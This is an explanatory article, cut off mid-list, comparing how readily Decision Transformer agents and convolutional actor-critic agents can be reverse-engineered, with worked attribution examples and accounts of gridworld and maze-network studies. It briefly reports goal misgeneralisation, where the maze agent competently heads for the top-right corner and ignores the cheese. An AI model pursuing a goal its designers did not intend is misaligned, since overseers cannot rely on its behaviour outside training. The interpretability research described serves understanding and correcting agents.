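# Are transformer sequence-model agents easier to reverse-engineer than actor-critic networks?

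## The two kinds of agent and what it takes to explain one

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act from a numerical score called reward. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a reward (often zero), until the episode ends. In modern systems a neural network chooses the action. Training adjusts the network's thousands or millions of numerical weights until the agent performs well, but a person can't simply read the reasons for its actions from the finished weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover those reasons by working out which internal parts of the network produce which behaviour, and how.

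Researchers have tried to reverse-engineer two kinds of agent. One is a transformer, the architecture behind language models, which learns to predict the next action in recorded play. The other is an actor-critic agent, a convolutional or recurrent network that learns by trial and error and outputs a policy and an estimate of future reward. The idea that transformers are easier to reverse-engineer took shape in early 2023, in an exchange between people working on each kind.

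### The Decision Transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, turned reinforcement learning into a prediction problem. They start from a fixed set of recorded episodes. For each step $t$ of an episode they compute the return-to-go (RTG), which is the reward still to be collected from that step to the end:

$$\hat R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

They then write the episode as one long sequence, with a triple of return-to-go, state and action for every step:

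$$\hat R_1, s_1, a_1, \hat R_2, s_2, a_2, \dots$$

Learned maps turn each return, state and action into a token, a vector that the transformer takes as input. All tokens have the same width, and the three tokens of a step share a learned time vector that marks when they occurred. The transformer is causal, so each position can use earlier tokens but not later ones. At each state token, the network predicts the next action, and training pushes that prediction towards the recorded action. Training is offline, meaning the network never plays during it, and the network learns no separate estimate of how good a state is.

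During training, the return-to-go (RTG) works as a label. The network learns what a player who went on to collect that much reward did in that state. At run time nobody knows the future reward, so the user picks a target, usually a high one. After each action, the user's program lowers the target by the reward just received and feeds it in with the new state. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a model trained only on random walks on a graph, which can produce short paths to the goal when the target is the highest possible return.

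Joseph Bloom's *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, a post from early 2023, shows how the return-to-go (RTG) affects a tiny Decision Transformer trained on the gridworld game Dynamic Obstacles. The agent sees a 7 by 7 patch of squares and can turn left, turn right or go forward. Reaching the green goal square earns up to 1, less if it takes longer. Walking into a wall or one of the randomly moving balls ends the episode with −1. When Bloom set the RTG to −1, the agent failed reliably. At 0 it mostly survived without reaching the goal, and near 1 it went to the goal. Values in between worked badly. For example, an agent given a target of 0.3 tended to collect closer to 0.8, which Bloom attributed to how few recorded episodes ended with a low positive reward.

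The term "sequence-model agent" covers several related methods that choose actions by predicting the next item in a sequence. *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023) describes two. The Trajectory Transformer of Janner and colleagues splits every dimension of the input into discrete tokens and searches over likely continuations before acting. A variant by Zheng and colleagues makes the policy random enough to explore, so that training can continue online, from the agent's own play. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) names trajectory stitching as the approach's central limitation, meaning that it has difficulty joining the good half of one recorded episode to the good half of another.

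### The actor-critic network

An actor-critic network has two outputs. For the current state, the actor assigns a probability to each action, and the critic estimates the reward still to come as a single number, called the value. So an actor-critic network has to estimate future reward, which a Decision Transformer takes as an input.

The usual training method is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The agent plays for a while with its current weights, and for each action the training program computes an advantage $A_t$, roughly how much better things went than the critic had estimated; it then makes actions with positive advantage more probable, makes the others less so, and moves the critic's estimates towards the returns that the agent really got. PPO limits each update by maximising the average of

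$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

where $\rho_t$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one and $\epsilon$ is a small constant, so that a single batch of play gives no incentive to change the policy drastically. Then the program throws the batch away and the agent plays again. This is online training.

The body of the network sits between the input and the two outputs. In a convolutional body, small grids of weights called filters slide across the image and compute a number at every place. The map that one filter produces is called a channel, and a layer stacks dozens of them. In a gridworld, one channel might hold large values wherever there is a ball and small values elsewhere. A recurrent body also carries numbers over from one step to the next, so the agent can act on something it no longer sees. Some networks, such as the Deep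 Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), combine the two and keep their memory as a stack of maps. The DRC updates its maps several times before each action.

### The tools

Start with the transformer, because one feature of it carries most of the argument. Every token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that vector. Bloom's model has one layer, with two attention heads and a small fully connected network (an MLP) after them. The final vector at the state token is therefore a plain sum:

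$$x = e + h_0 + h_1 + m$$

Here $e$ is the state token's starting vector, $h_0$ and $h_1$ are what the heads add, and $m$ is what the MLP adds. Each action's score, or logit, is the dot product of $x$ with that action's output vector, so the logit is a sum of one term per component. Splitting it this way is called direct logit attribution. Only differences between logits affect the action probabilities, so Bloom uses a preference direction, the output vector for "forward" minus the one for "right", and measures how much each component adds to $x$ in that direction.

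The sum is exact, but people often claim that it shows more than it does. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated note on a Columbia University page, explains that if a researcher adds a vector $v$ to the stream halfway through a deep transformer, the final vector does not simply shift by $v$, because every later layer receives a different input and responds to it non-linearly. The note also weakens the argument from architecture by showing that one can write the activations of a network with no residual connections as a weighted sum of its layers' outputs too, with weight one on the latest layer and zero on the rest. On this view, methods that treat the stream as linear have to be justified by their results. The objection applies less to Bloom's model than to most, since he removed the layer normalisation (a rescaling step that makes the arithmetic non-linear) and used only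 one layer, so there was hardly any later computation for a change to affect.

Attention heads move information between tokens, and researchers can study two parts of each head separately. The QK circuit determines which tokens the head attends to, and the OV circuit determines what it then writes into the residual stream. In Bloom's agent, the state position can attend to only two tokens, the RTG and the state itself. When the square in front of the agent contains anything, head 1's QK weights shift attention from the RTG to the state. Its OV weights then translate an object in that square into a push against going forward. The shift in attention also matters because the RTG token's own vector points towards "forward" (its dot product with the forward-minus-right direction is about 1.13), and a head that doesn't attend to the RTG passes none of that on.

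The remaining tools work on either kind of network.

Ablation means removing a component's output, or replacing it with its average, and seeing which behaviour disappears. Bloom ablated the two heads and the MLP one at a time. Without head 1, an agent with an RTG of 0.9 walked into balls. An agent with an RTG of −1, which should stay out of the goal, entered it from above without head 0 and from the left without the MLP. A commenter on the post found this localisation surprisingly strong. Bloom agreed, but saw no strong reason to expect it in larger models.

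Activation patching copies an internal value from one run into another. For example, one run might have a ball ahead and another a clear path, both with a target of 0.9. If copying head 1's output from the first run into the second makes the agent turn away from an empty square, then that output carries the information that something is ahead, which ablation cannot establish. In a convolutional network, the same experiment would copy a channel's map. Bloom had not done any patching when he wrote the post, but he listed it as a next step. Patching would suit a task that requires memory, such as the one in his May 2023 follow-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, where a three-layer Decision Transformer sees an instruction object and must then go to the matching one of two places. Swapping the instruction's internal representation between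 runs should send the agent to the other place.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a concept, such as "the goal is to my left", from a network's internal values. When a probe succeeds, those values contain the information in an easily readable form, but the network may not use it. The probe may also be detecting something other than the intended concept. In Dynamic Obstacles, for example, the goal is always in a corner, so a probe for the goal could do well by using information about the walls.

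### What counts as reverse-engineered

There is no agreed threshold at which a network counts as understood. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review whose long list of authors includes Bloom, judged that the field's methods still needed conceptual as well as practical improvement. So it pays to be specific about what a given study has achieved. Roughly in order of difficulty:

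1. The researcher localises a behaviour. Ablating head 1 makes the agent hit balls, and ablating other parts does not.
2. The researcher finds a representation: a direction, channel or set of units whose value tracks something in the world, such as a ball in the square ahead.
3. The researcher changes that representation and the behaviour changes as predicted beforehand. Writing "ball ahead" into the network makes the agent turn on an open path.
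4. The researcher reads the algorithm from the weights, well enough to state the steps from input to action and to say what the network will do on inputs that played no part in working them out.

Localisation alone is weak evidence, because a damaged network can fail for reasons that have little to do with what the missing part normally did. Studies also don't always follow the stages in order. Bloom localised several behaviours, then went directly to the weights for one of them, ball avoidance, with hardly any targeted intervention in between. He got a readable account of that behaviour but left others unexplained, including a general tendency to circle the grid clockwise. He called the whole analysis "proof of concept (and practice!)" rather than rigorous evidence.

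### What "easier" could mean

"Easier" runs together at least three claims, and evidence for one may say little about the others.

"Easier" could mean less labour. A researcher studying a transformer has a standard decomposition and ready-made software, while one studying an unusual convolutional design may have to write the tools first. Bloom, for example, built his model to run in TransformerLens, a library that records every internal value. Part of this advantage exists because the field has concentrated on transformers, and it could shrink as researchers build tools for other designs.

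"Easier" could mean that the researcher can explain more of the network. Judging that requires measuring how much is left unexplained, since a clear account of one attention head can still leave much of the network unexplained.

"Easier" could also mean that the resulting explanations better predict the effects of interventions. This sense matters most to anyone who wants to correct an agent or know in advance how it will fail, and it doesn't always match how much labour the explanation takes. A quick decomposition can produce a tidy explanation that fails when someone edits the network, while a network that is hard to decompose can still respond predictably to an edit.

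### The exchange of 2023

Alex Turner, who was then supervising a team of researchers studying a maze-solving network, commented under Bloom's post. The team had reproduced agents that earlier researchers had trained to look for cheese in mazes from Procgen, a suite of procedurally generated games. Bloom asked him about the pros and cons of doing this kind of analysis on Decision Transformers compared with actor-critic networks, and suggested studying analogous circuits in both.

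Turner answered by listing the parts of his network, which PPO had trained on raw pixels. It used the Impala design, which has three blocks followed by a fully connected layer and the two outputs. Each block has a convolution, a pooling step that shrinks the maps, and two sub-blocks of further convolutions. Turner counted sixteen convolutional layers (the layout he posted has fifteen, plus the fully connected one) and called the architecture "mech-int-ungodly". He wrote that the trouble was "no linearity from decomposing an ongoing residual stream into head-contributions". Another reader guessed that convolutional networks would be harder to work with. Bloom replied that they probably were, though he suspected that a gradient-based way of dividing credit among their layers was quite doable.

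Turner's network has residual connections, since each sub-block adds its input back to its output, but no single stream runs from start to finish. The convolution and pooling at the start of every block transform whatever came before, and the fully connected layer mixes everything again before the outputs, so nobody can split an action's logit into direct contributions from each convolutional layer. This makes the network more work to explain, or at most limits how much of it one can account for. It does not show that explanations of such a network predict interventions any worse, and Turner had some evidence to the contrary. In *All of TurnTrout's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his posts under that username, he recalled that the first thing he tried on the network, in January 2023, was a vector meant to hide the cheese from it, and that it worked on the few mazes he had looked at.

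The exchange was a lopsided comparison anyway. It set a single-layer transformer with two input tokens, three possible actions and no normalisation against a deep network that took in pixels. Bloom had also tuned the transformer's settings to make it as interpretable as he could. Size, input and training method differed along with the architecture, and any of them could account for the difference in difficulty. Bloom was close to having a fairer test, because his recorded play came from a PPO agent that he had trained on the same game, Dynamic Obstacles, but his post analyses only the transformer.

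## Why sequence-model agents may be easier to explain

Turner struggled with the maze network because he had no way to divide an action's score among its layers. A researcher can do this in a transformer with a few lines of algebra, which is the main reason to expect sequence-model agents to be easier to explain. Two lesser reasons are that a Decision Transformer gives each observation, action and return its own position, and that researchers can study it with software written for language models.

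### Splitting a decision into parts

The algebra starts from the way a network turns logits into probabilities. The softmax function gives action $a$, with logit $\ell_a$, the probability

$$p_a = \frac{e^{\ell_a}}{\sum_b e^{\ell_b}}$$

Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities stay as they were. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) draws the practical conclusion that only differences between logits mean anything. For two actions, say forward ($F$) and right ($R$), the difference fixes the odds:

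$$\frac{p_F}{p_R} = e^{\ell_F - \ell_R}$$

Each logit is the dot product of the final residual vector $x$ with that action's output vector, $u_F$ or $u_R$. The difference is therefore $d \cdot x$, where $d = u_F - u_R$ is the preference direction. In Bloom's one-layer agent $x = e + h_0 + h_1 + m$, and a dot product distributes over a sum, so

$$\ell_F - \ell_R = d\cdot e + d\cdot h_0 + d\cdot h_1 + d\cdot m$$

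Direct logit attribution assigns each component one number, and these numbers sum exactly to the logit difference. A model with $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer has $1 + L(H+1)$ such numbers.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the residual stream has three dimensions, the output vectors are $(2,0,1)$ for forward and $(0,1,1)$ for right, and a ball sits in front of the agent. Then $d = (2,-1,0)$.

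| Component | Vector it adds | Effect on forward | Effect on right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State token $e$ | (1, 0, 3) | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| Head 0 | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Head 1 | (−1, 0.5, 0) | −2 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| MLP | (−0.5, 1, 2) | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Sum | (0, 2, 4) | 4 | 6 | −2 |

The agent is about 7.4 times as likely to turn right as to go forward ($e^2 \approx 7.4$), and head 1 contributes most to this preference. The MLP raises the logit for forward but raises the logit for right by more, so it also favors turning right.

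A head's number splits again, by the token that the information came from. Let $\alpha$ be the share of head 1's attention on the return token, $g$ that token's vector, and $O_1$ the matrix of the head's OV circuit. With only two tokens to attend to,

$$h_1 = \alpha\, O_1 g + (1-\alpha)\, O_1 e$$

In the invented example, $\alpha = 0.1$. At full attention, the return token would push +2 towards forward and the state token −3. Weighted by attention, their contributions are $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$ and $0.9 \times (-3) = -2.7$, which add up to the −2.5 in the table.

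The state token's number can also be split into a sum if the token is a linear function of the observation. The token is linear in Joseph Bloom's agent because he removed the tanh that the original Decision Transformer applies at that point. The agent sees 49 squares, each described by three numbers, so $d \cdot e$ is a sum over 147 inputs plus a term for the time step. By Bloom's rough calculation from the weights, a wall directly ahead lowers the preference for forward over right by about 3.17, while an empty square there raises it by about 0.27. A few weights therefore account for much of the agent's wall avoidance.

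In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) applied this splitting to small attention-only language models. They expanded the output into a sum with one term for every path from an input token to the logits, and observed that the logits are a linear function of the tokens once the attention patterns are fixed. For a one-layer model, this leaves two tables per head, one showing how strongly each token attends to every other token and one showing how an attended token affects the prediction.

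Those tables can predict mistakes. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because it stores the two relationships separately and cannot tie a particular ending to a particular pair of words. Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors. The tables make the model easier to explain in the most useful sense, because they predict behaviour that nobody had set out to explain.

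They also conceded that the tables were far too large for anyone to hold in mind. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the second table has some 2.5 billion entries per head. Small agents largely avoid this problem. For Bloom's agent, the equivalent table from the state token to the logits has 147 inputs and three actions, or 441 entries.

Attribution is weakest for the MLP, which applies a nonlinear function to $e + h_0 + h_1$. It gives the MLP a single number without showing what drove it. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of most of their analysis, partly because they had much less success understanding them. According to the table, removing head 1 in the invented example should raise the difference by 2.5, from −2 to +0.5. But if the MLP had been amplifying head 1, its own number might also shrink from −2 to −0.5, and the difference would end at +2. Direct logit attribution captures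 only a component's direct effect, so researchers still have to check it by intervening.

*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports a test of attribution on a transformer trained to place digits in a puzzle with rows, columns and boxes. Attribution suggested that certain heads lower the logits of digits already present in the part of the grid they cover. The study then replaced each head's output with its average. Without the head for the middle three columns, the logits of illegal placements there rose by 1.43, while those in a control comparison fell by 0.17. Without a head covering the bottom three rows, they rose by 1.69, while the control logits fell by 0.22. In these two cases, the results supported the attribution.

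A researcher can also examine the partial sum in the residual stream after an intermediate layer. The logit lens, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets out formally, applies the output vectors to this partial sum. In an agent with several layers, this shows which action the network would favour if the remaining layers added nothing, and so gives a rough idea of where the network chooses its action.

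### Where the split breaks in a convolutional policy

Try the same thing on the maze network. After the last block of convolutions it applies a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, and flattens the maps into one long list. It multiplies the list by a dense weight matrix $W$, adds a constant vector $b$, applies another ReLU, and only then computes the logits. If $v$ is the flattened stack of maps, then

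$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W\,\text{ReLU}(v) + b\big), \qquad \ell_F - \ell_R = d \cdot z$$

The maps in $v$ are themselves a sum, since each of the block's two sub-blocks adds its output to its input, but a ReLU is then applied to that sum. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that at one place in one map the first sub-block adds 3, the second adds −2, and nothing else contributes. The ReLU receives 1 and outputs 1. Alone, the first sub-block would have produced 3 and the second 0, which do not add up to 1. Removing the first lowers the output by 1, and removing the second raises it by 2. Neither way of dividing the credit is obviously better, and the second ReLU repeats the problem after the dense layer has mixed the values from every channel and place. The contributions of earlier blocks are even harder to separate, because they also pass through a pooling step that keeps only the largest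 number in each patch.

Elhage and colleagues noted that the transformer's linear residual stream is unusual. Even ResNets, the closest widely used relatives of transformers, apply nonlinear functions either to the stream itself or whenever a layer takes input from it.

There are two workarounds, but each has a drawback. The difference $d \cdot z$ splits exactly over the units of the dense layer, but each unit can depend on the whole maze, so the split doesn't show much about what each convolution contributed. The other workaround is to use gradients. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used integrated gradients to attribute a convolutional agent's value output to features in a hidden layer, and so find which objects on the screen raised or lowered it. This method averages the gradient along a path from a baseline input to the real one. Bloom described his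 own attribution as a single-step version of it. One step is exact for a linear function, because the gradient is the same everywhere, but a curved function needs many steps, and the answer depends on the choice of baseline.

Freezing attention has a counterpart in convolutional networks. If a researcher holds fixed which units are on and which number each pooling step kept, the network is linear around that input. The difference is how much has to be held fixed. Bloom's agent has one attention share per head and, according to the training command in his project's documentation, 256 hidden units in the MLP. The maze network has 3.5 million weights, takes in a 64 by 64 colour image and has 32,768 activations at one layer about halfway through. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), the paper that came out of Turner's project, bases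 its account on looking through the channels and intervening on the ones that seemed to matter, rather than on splitting the logits.

A Decision Transformer can lose the advantage too. In the original Decision Transformer work, the Atari agents played from pixels, and a convolutional encoder produced the state token. For an agent like that, the exact split goes back only as far as the state token.

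### What separate tokens make possible

A transformer has an attention weight for every earlier token, so a researcher can at least see which past steps an attention head drew on. A recurrent network keeps an earlier observation only as a change to a shared memory, and that memory doesn't record which step produced which numbers.

*Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces* (2024) goes further by splitting a combined action, such as moving and attacking at once, into several tokens. In one game, several heads attended specifically to the attack token. In another example, as the agent rounded a corner, heads attended to the earlier steps at which it had turned. The paper concludes that separate tokens make the model easier to interpret than an ordinary Decision Transformer, which uses one token for the whole action.

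That conclusion rests on attention maps, though, and an attention weight shows only where the information comes from. Head 1 in Bloom's agent attends to the state token whether a wall, a ball or the goal is ahead. The head's effect on the action depends on the OV circuit, which attention maps don't show.

Separate positions also help with activation patching. If every return, state and action has its own position, a researcher can overwrite the state from four steps ago and leave everything else alone. A convolutional policy that takes one image has no such positions, but its feature maps keep the rough layout of the scene, so a researcher can still overwrite one location in one channel.

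The return-to-go (RTG), the target return given to a Decision Transformer as input, may also make it easier to find the cause of a behaviour. To do that, a researcher wants two runs that differ in one respect and end in different actions. With most agents, this means editing the observation, which often changes more than intended. With a Decision Transformer, the researcher can keep the board the same and change only the target. The return token in Bloom's agent is a linear function of one number, so the tokens for targets of −1 and 0.9 differ by exactly 1.9 times a fixed vector. Bloom hoped that switching behaviours on and off in this way would help to find circuits.

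*Decision Transformer Pocket*, a model published on Hugging Face with a self-reported test, is a clear example. An agent in a corridor could take a nearby reward of 0.4 or fetch a key, pass a door and collect a treasure. The model, which has 18,371 parameters, took the small reward in all 300 episodes with a target of 0.4 and the treasure in all 300 with a target of 1. A control policy that copied the same recorded actions without receiving a target matched the 0.4 target in 33.3% of episodes and the target of 1 in 66.7%. These rates add up to 100%, as they would for a policy that always went to the same destination from each of the three starting points. The control had only 595 parameters, but its size hardly matters here because a policy that never receives the target cannot respond to it.

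This advantage comes more from the conditioning than from the transformer. An actor-critic network trained with a goal or target score as an input would allow the same contrasts.

### Borrowed tools

Most current mechanistic interpretability methods come from work on language models, and a Decision Transformer is similar enough in structure for them to apply. Bloom ran his model in TransformerLens and wrote a common transformer class to keep the architecture uniform across his project. He also built an app in which a person plays the gridworld and watches attention, attributions and action preferences change with each move.

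*DT-Circuits* (2026), by sadhumitha-s, provides several interpretability methods for a Decision Transformer built on TransformerLens. They include direct logit attribution, activation patching, path patching, which follows an effect along a particular connection, and an automated search (ACDC) for the smallest set of components that still performs a task. The project's description doesn't report any circuit found with these tools, so for now it is evidence only that the tools save labour.

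*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports results on a different agent, which plays a game of sorting nine objects into four buckets. One of two hidden rules decides which shape belongs in which bucket, and the agent's only feedback is whether the game accepted each move. The agent is a six-layer transformer that takes in the board and up to eight past rounds as a sequence of tokens. It learned first from scripted play and then online with an actor-critic method, so it is both a sequence-model agent and an actor-critic one. Its simple strategy is to try the mapping that fits one rule and switch to the other if the game rejects the move.

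Tan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the vectors at the tokens where the agent makes its decisions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a vector as a long list of numbers, most of them zero, in the hope that each nonzero entry stands for one concept. Some entries were easy to interpret. One was active when the agent opened an episode by sending a circle to bucket 1, a move that is right under only one of the rules and succeeded about half the time.

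The overall scores are more mixed. Tan and colleagues kept only entries that were right about a concept at least 80% of the time. Together, the entries for a chosen bucket covered every decision for that bucket, and those for a chosen shape covered 78.5%. But the entries make different mistakes, and these add up when the entries are pooled. A pooled bucket group was right only 51.3% of the time it was active, and a pooled shape group 72.2%.

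Some of this agreement was also to be expected, because training pushed the autoencoder to predict the agent's action scores and the tested concepts were parts of the chosen action. The tool was easy to borrow and produced readable features, but the study did not edit an entry to see whether the agent's move changed, so it is still unknown whether the agent uses those features.

The strength of the tools argument also changes as new tools appear. In 2024, the paper on multi-token actions reported that researchers had fewer options for Decision Transformers than for language models. Convolutional agents have some tools of their own, such as UlisseMini's *circrl*, a small library for circuits-style work on reinforcement-learning agents.

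### Bloom's one-layer agent

Bloom's analysis of Dynamic Obstacles uses most of these advantages. He trained transformers with zero to two layers, widths of 32 to 128 dimensions, two or four heads, and one to nine time steps of context. He kept the model that performed well most robustly, which had one layer, 128 dimensions, two heads and a context of only the current time step.

He first used the return-to-go (RTG) to list what the agent had to be able to do, then ablated the heads and the MLP one at a time and examined the state token's direct contribution.

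| Behaviour | RTG −1 | RTG 0 | RTG 0.9 | Where Bloom located it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids walls | yes | yes | yes | State token's starting vector |
| Avoids balls | no | yes | yes | Head 1 |
| Avoids the goal | yes | yes | no | Head 0 from above, MLP from the left |

The agent appears not to walk into walls, although that would be an easy way to score −1. The heads also affect behavior in only one direction. Head 0 keeps the agent out of the goal when the target is low but does not push it in when the target is high. Head 1 keeps it away from balls when the target is zero or positive but does not push it into them when the target is −1. Replacing a component with its average gave similar results to replacing it with zero, so the findings are less likely to depend on the choice of ablation.

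Attribution helps to explain why the ablations worked. At a target of −1, removing head 0 eliminated its direct contribution against going forward and also reduced the MLP's contribution in the same direction. The MLP was therefore amplifying the head's effect, much as in the invented example above, so the head's direct contribution understates its importance.

To avoid a ball, head 1 shifts its attention from the return token to the state token and writes a push against going forward. The weights also show that when there is no wall ahead, the state token's own vector usually pushes strongly towards forward. The MLP strengthens head 1's output enough to outweigh that push. The return token's vector hardly separates right from left (a dot product of about −0.16), so attending to it less weakens the push towards forward without favouring either turn.

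However, head 1's OV circuit also pushes against forward when the goal is in the square ahead, yet the agent with a high target still enters the goal. The state token seems to offset this. By Bloom's rough calculation, the goal square adds about 1.42 to the preference for forward, while a ball adds only 0.14. Both figures depend heavily on the numeric codes the game uses for its objects. In a comment under the post, Bloom added that the results were mostly the same, and a little easier to interpret, with a better encoding.

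This account is more complete than anyone could have gotten by splitting the maze network's logits, and it required few tools. However, Bloom relied on linear attribution and on playing the game himself, and he acknowledged that he might have missed counterexamples.

The conditions also favoured interpretability. The network was tiny and had no layer normalisation, and Bloom kept training long after the loss had stopped falling meaningfully, so that weight decay, which penalises large weights, would favour a general solution over a memorised one. He found some evidence that the model performed well long before it was interpretable, and he suspected that many capable models never form neat abstractions. If so, this agent was readable partly because of its training schedule, and a transformer that had stopped training earlier at the same score might have been much harder to interpret. Bloom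 called the result only weak evidence about more complicated Decision Transformers.

The next steps in his project's documentation include getting PPO to work with a transformer, then analysing that agent alongside the Decision Transformer and a behavioural clone, a network trained to copy recorded actions. This comparison would have helped most because all three agents would share one architecture, so any difference in how easy they were to reverse-engineer would have to come from the training.

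## What convolutional actor-critic policies have yielded

Mini, Turner and colleagues couldn't divide the maze network's logits among its layers, but they explained a fair amount of the network by guessing what some of its channels represented and editing them.

### The maze network

Langosco and colleagues trained the network for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated mazes. The agent, drawn as a mouse, earned a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the five-by-five patch of squares at the top right. When they later put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes ignored it and went to the corner. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent acts competently but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

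The network receives the whole maze at once and has no memory. Each of its three Impala blocks has a pooling step that halves the width and height of the feature maps, from 64 to 32, then 16, then 8. Most of the team's work concerns a layer midway through the second block, which has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid.

Like the ReLUs and the dense layer, the output layer makes attribution harder. Langosco and colleagues used the same 15 outputs for every game, although the mouse has only five actions. The probability of some moves is therefore the sum of three outputs' probabilities, while others have only one output, so a single preference direction doesn't give the odds between two moves.

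### Cheese or corner

Mini and colleagues first tested whether they could predict the mouse's choice without examining the network's internals. They ran the network on 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 runs in which the cheese lay outside the training patch and the maze had a decision square, where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs. A logistic regression on three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was far from the corner, many steps from the decision square, or far from the decision square in a straight line.

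The last of these is odd, because walls make straight-line distance irrelevant to an agent whose only goal is to arrive quickly. The team inferred that seeing the cheese close by attracts the mouse, but the evidence for this is thin. Dropping straight-line distance from the regression lowers its accuracy only to 81.7%. When the team ran the regression on 13 networks that differed in the size of the training patch, straight-line distance had no effect in three of them and the opposite effect in one. The evidence is stronger for distance from the cheese to the corner, which had the same sign in all 13 networks. Dropping it lowers accuracy to 75.9%.

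### Eleven maps of the cheese

Peli Grietzer, one of the team, looked through the channels in the middle layer and noticed that channel 55 had positive activations where the cheese was and negative activations elsewhere. When the cheese moved, the positive activations moved with it. The team found eleven such channels out of 128 by eye.

They then used a form of activation patching to test whether the eleven channels carry only the position of the cheese. If so, swapping in the channels' values from another maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. Across 200 mazes, this swap changed the most likely move at the decision square 11% of the time, compared with 40% when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze. So the channels mostly carry the position of the cheese, though 11% is too high for them to carry nothing else.

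A second test compared the eleven channels with eleven random ones by measuring how much the swap changed the action probabilities, averaged over every open square of 30 mazes.

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese channels are sensitive to where the cheese was, as the hypothesis predicts, but Turner had expected a bigger gap. The team suspected that they had picked channels with unusually large effects of every kind, and that averaging over all squares hides the few where the mouse has a real choice. The difference at decision squares, 40% against 11%, fits the second explanation.

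### Steering the mouse

The best-known result is an edit to a single number. The team set one of the 32,768 activations in the middle layer, a square of channel 55, to +5.5, and the mouse often headed for the matching part of the maze. To measure this they removed the cheese, targeted each open square in turn, and scored the shortest path to it by the geometric mean of the probabilities of its moves:

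$$P_{\text{path}} = \Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}$$

Here $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the edited policy makes the right move at step $i$ of $t$. On 13 by 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when the team edited only channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. On a ten-step path, a score of 0.647 means the mouse has about a 1.3% chance of reaching the target without a wrong move, and 0.695 means about 2.6%. The edit worked less well the further the target was from the route to the top right. Real cheese attracted the mouse more strongly than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the team did not find.

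They also steered the mouse with whole vectors. The "cheese vector" is the middle layer's activations with cheese in the maze minus its activations without. The team computed it once, with the mouse at the start, and subtracted it at every later position. Across 100 mazes, this greatly reduced the probability of moving towards the cheese at the decision square. Random numbers of similar size made the mouse's behaviour incoherent, so the vector's effect isn't just general damage to the network. The vector works in another maze only if the cheese there is within about two squares of where it was in the maze used to compute the vector, which suggests that subtracting it stops the network from detecting cheese in one spot. In a few mazes, though, subtracting the vector and removing the cheese led to different behaviour.

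Adding the cheese vector has little effect. A "top-right vector", made by comparing a maze with a copy that has an open path to the extreme corner, also works in only one direction. Adding it draws the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it does not keep the mouse away. Bloom's ablations were similarly one-directional. The team was surprised that subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector at the same time produced both effects.

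### Why a person can read a channel

Because each filter slides across the whole image, the response to the cheese moves left when the cheese does. Mini and colleagues explain in their post on the work that each convolution passes information only a short distance, so by the middle of the network, cheese in one corner of the screen can affect only nearby activations. Only the dense layer at the end combines information from distant parts of the maze. A channel is therefore a coarse picture of the maze, and changing one activation in it changes the picture at one place.

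The ReLU also helps because it acts on each number separately, which gives researchers a reason to expect individual channels to mean something (a privileged basis). It also lets them rule out some paths through the network. The sub-block after the middle layer starts with a ReLU, so channel 55's negative values can't enter its convolutions and can only pass through the residual connection. When the team replaced all of the channel's values except the edited square with smoothed ones, steering worked about as well as before. They concluded that the positive values are mainly responsible for the steering effect.

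The meaning of channel 55 is more disputed than the location it points to. A commenter asked why the team called it part of the mouse's "cheese-seeking motivation" when it might just record where the cheese is. The reply was that changing where the agent thinks the cheese is counts as retargeting the motivation, since any motivation must eventually reduce to simple computations like this one. But the more modest reading, that the channel only records the cheese's location, explains the experiments equally well.

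### Saliency maps and the case for intervention

Before researchers began editing channels, they usually explained game-playing networks with saliency maps. These heat maps show which parts of the screen most affect the network's output, and are made by taking gradients or by blurring or masking patches of the image. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that were based on such maps, only three of which were accompanied by any further experiment.

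They then tested three claims of their own on convolutional actor-critic agents, using a version of the Atari games that let them change the game's state rather than the pixels.

- In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out a wall of bricks, and a popular story is that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall. The saliency map lights up on the tunnel. But when Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel sideways, the bright area did not reliably follow it.
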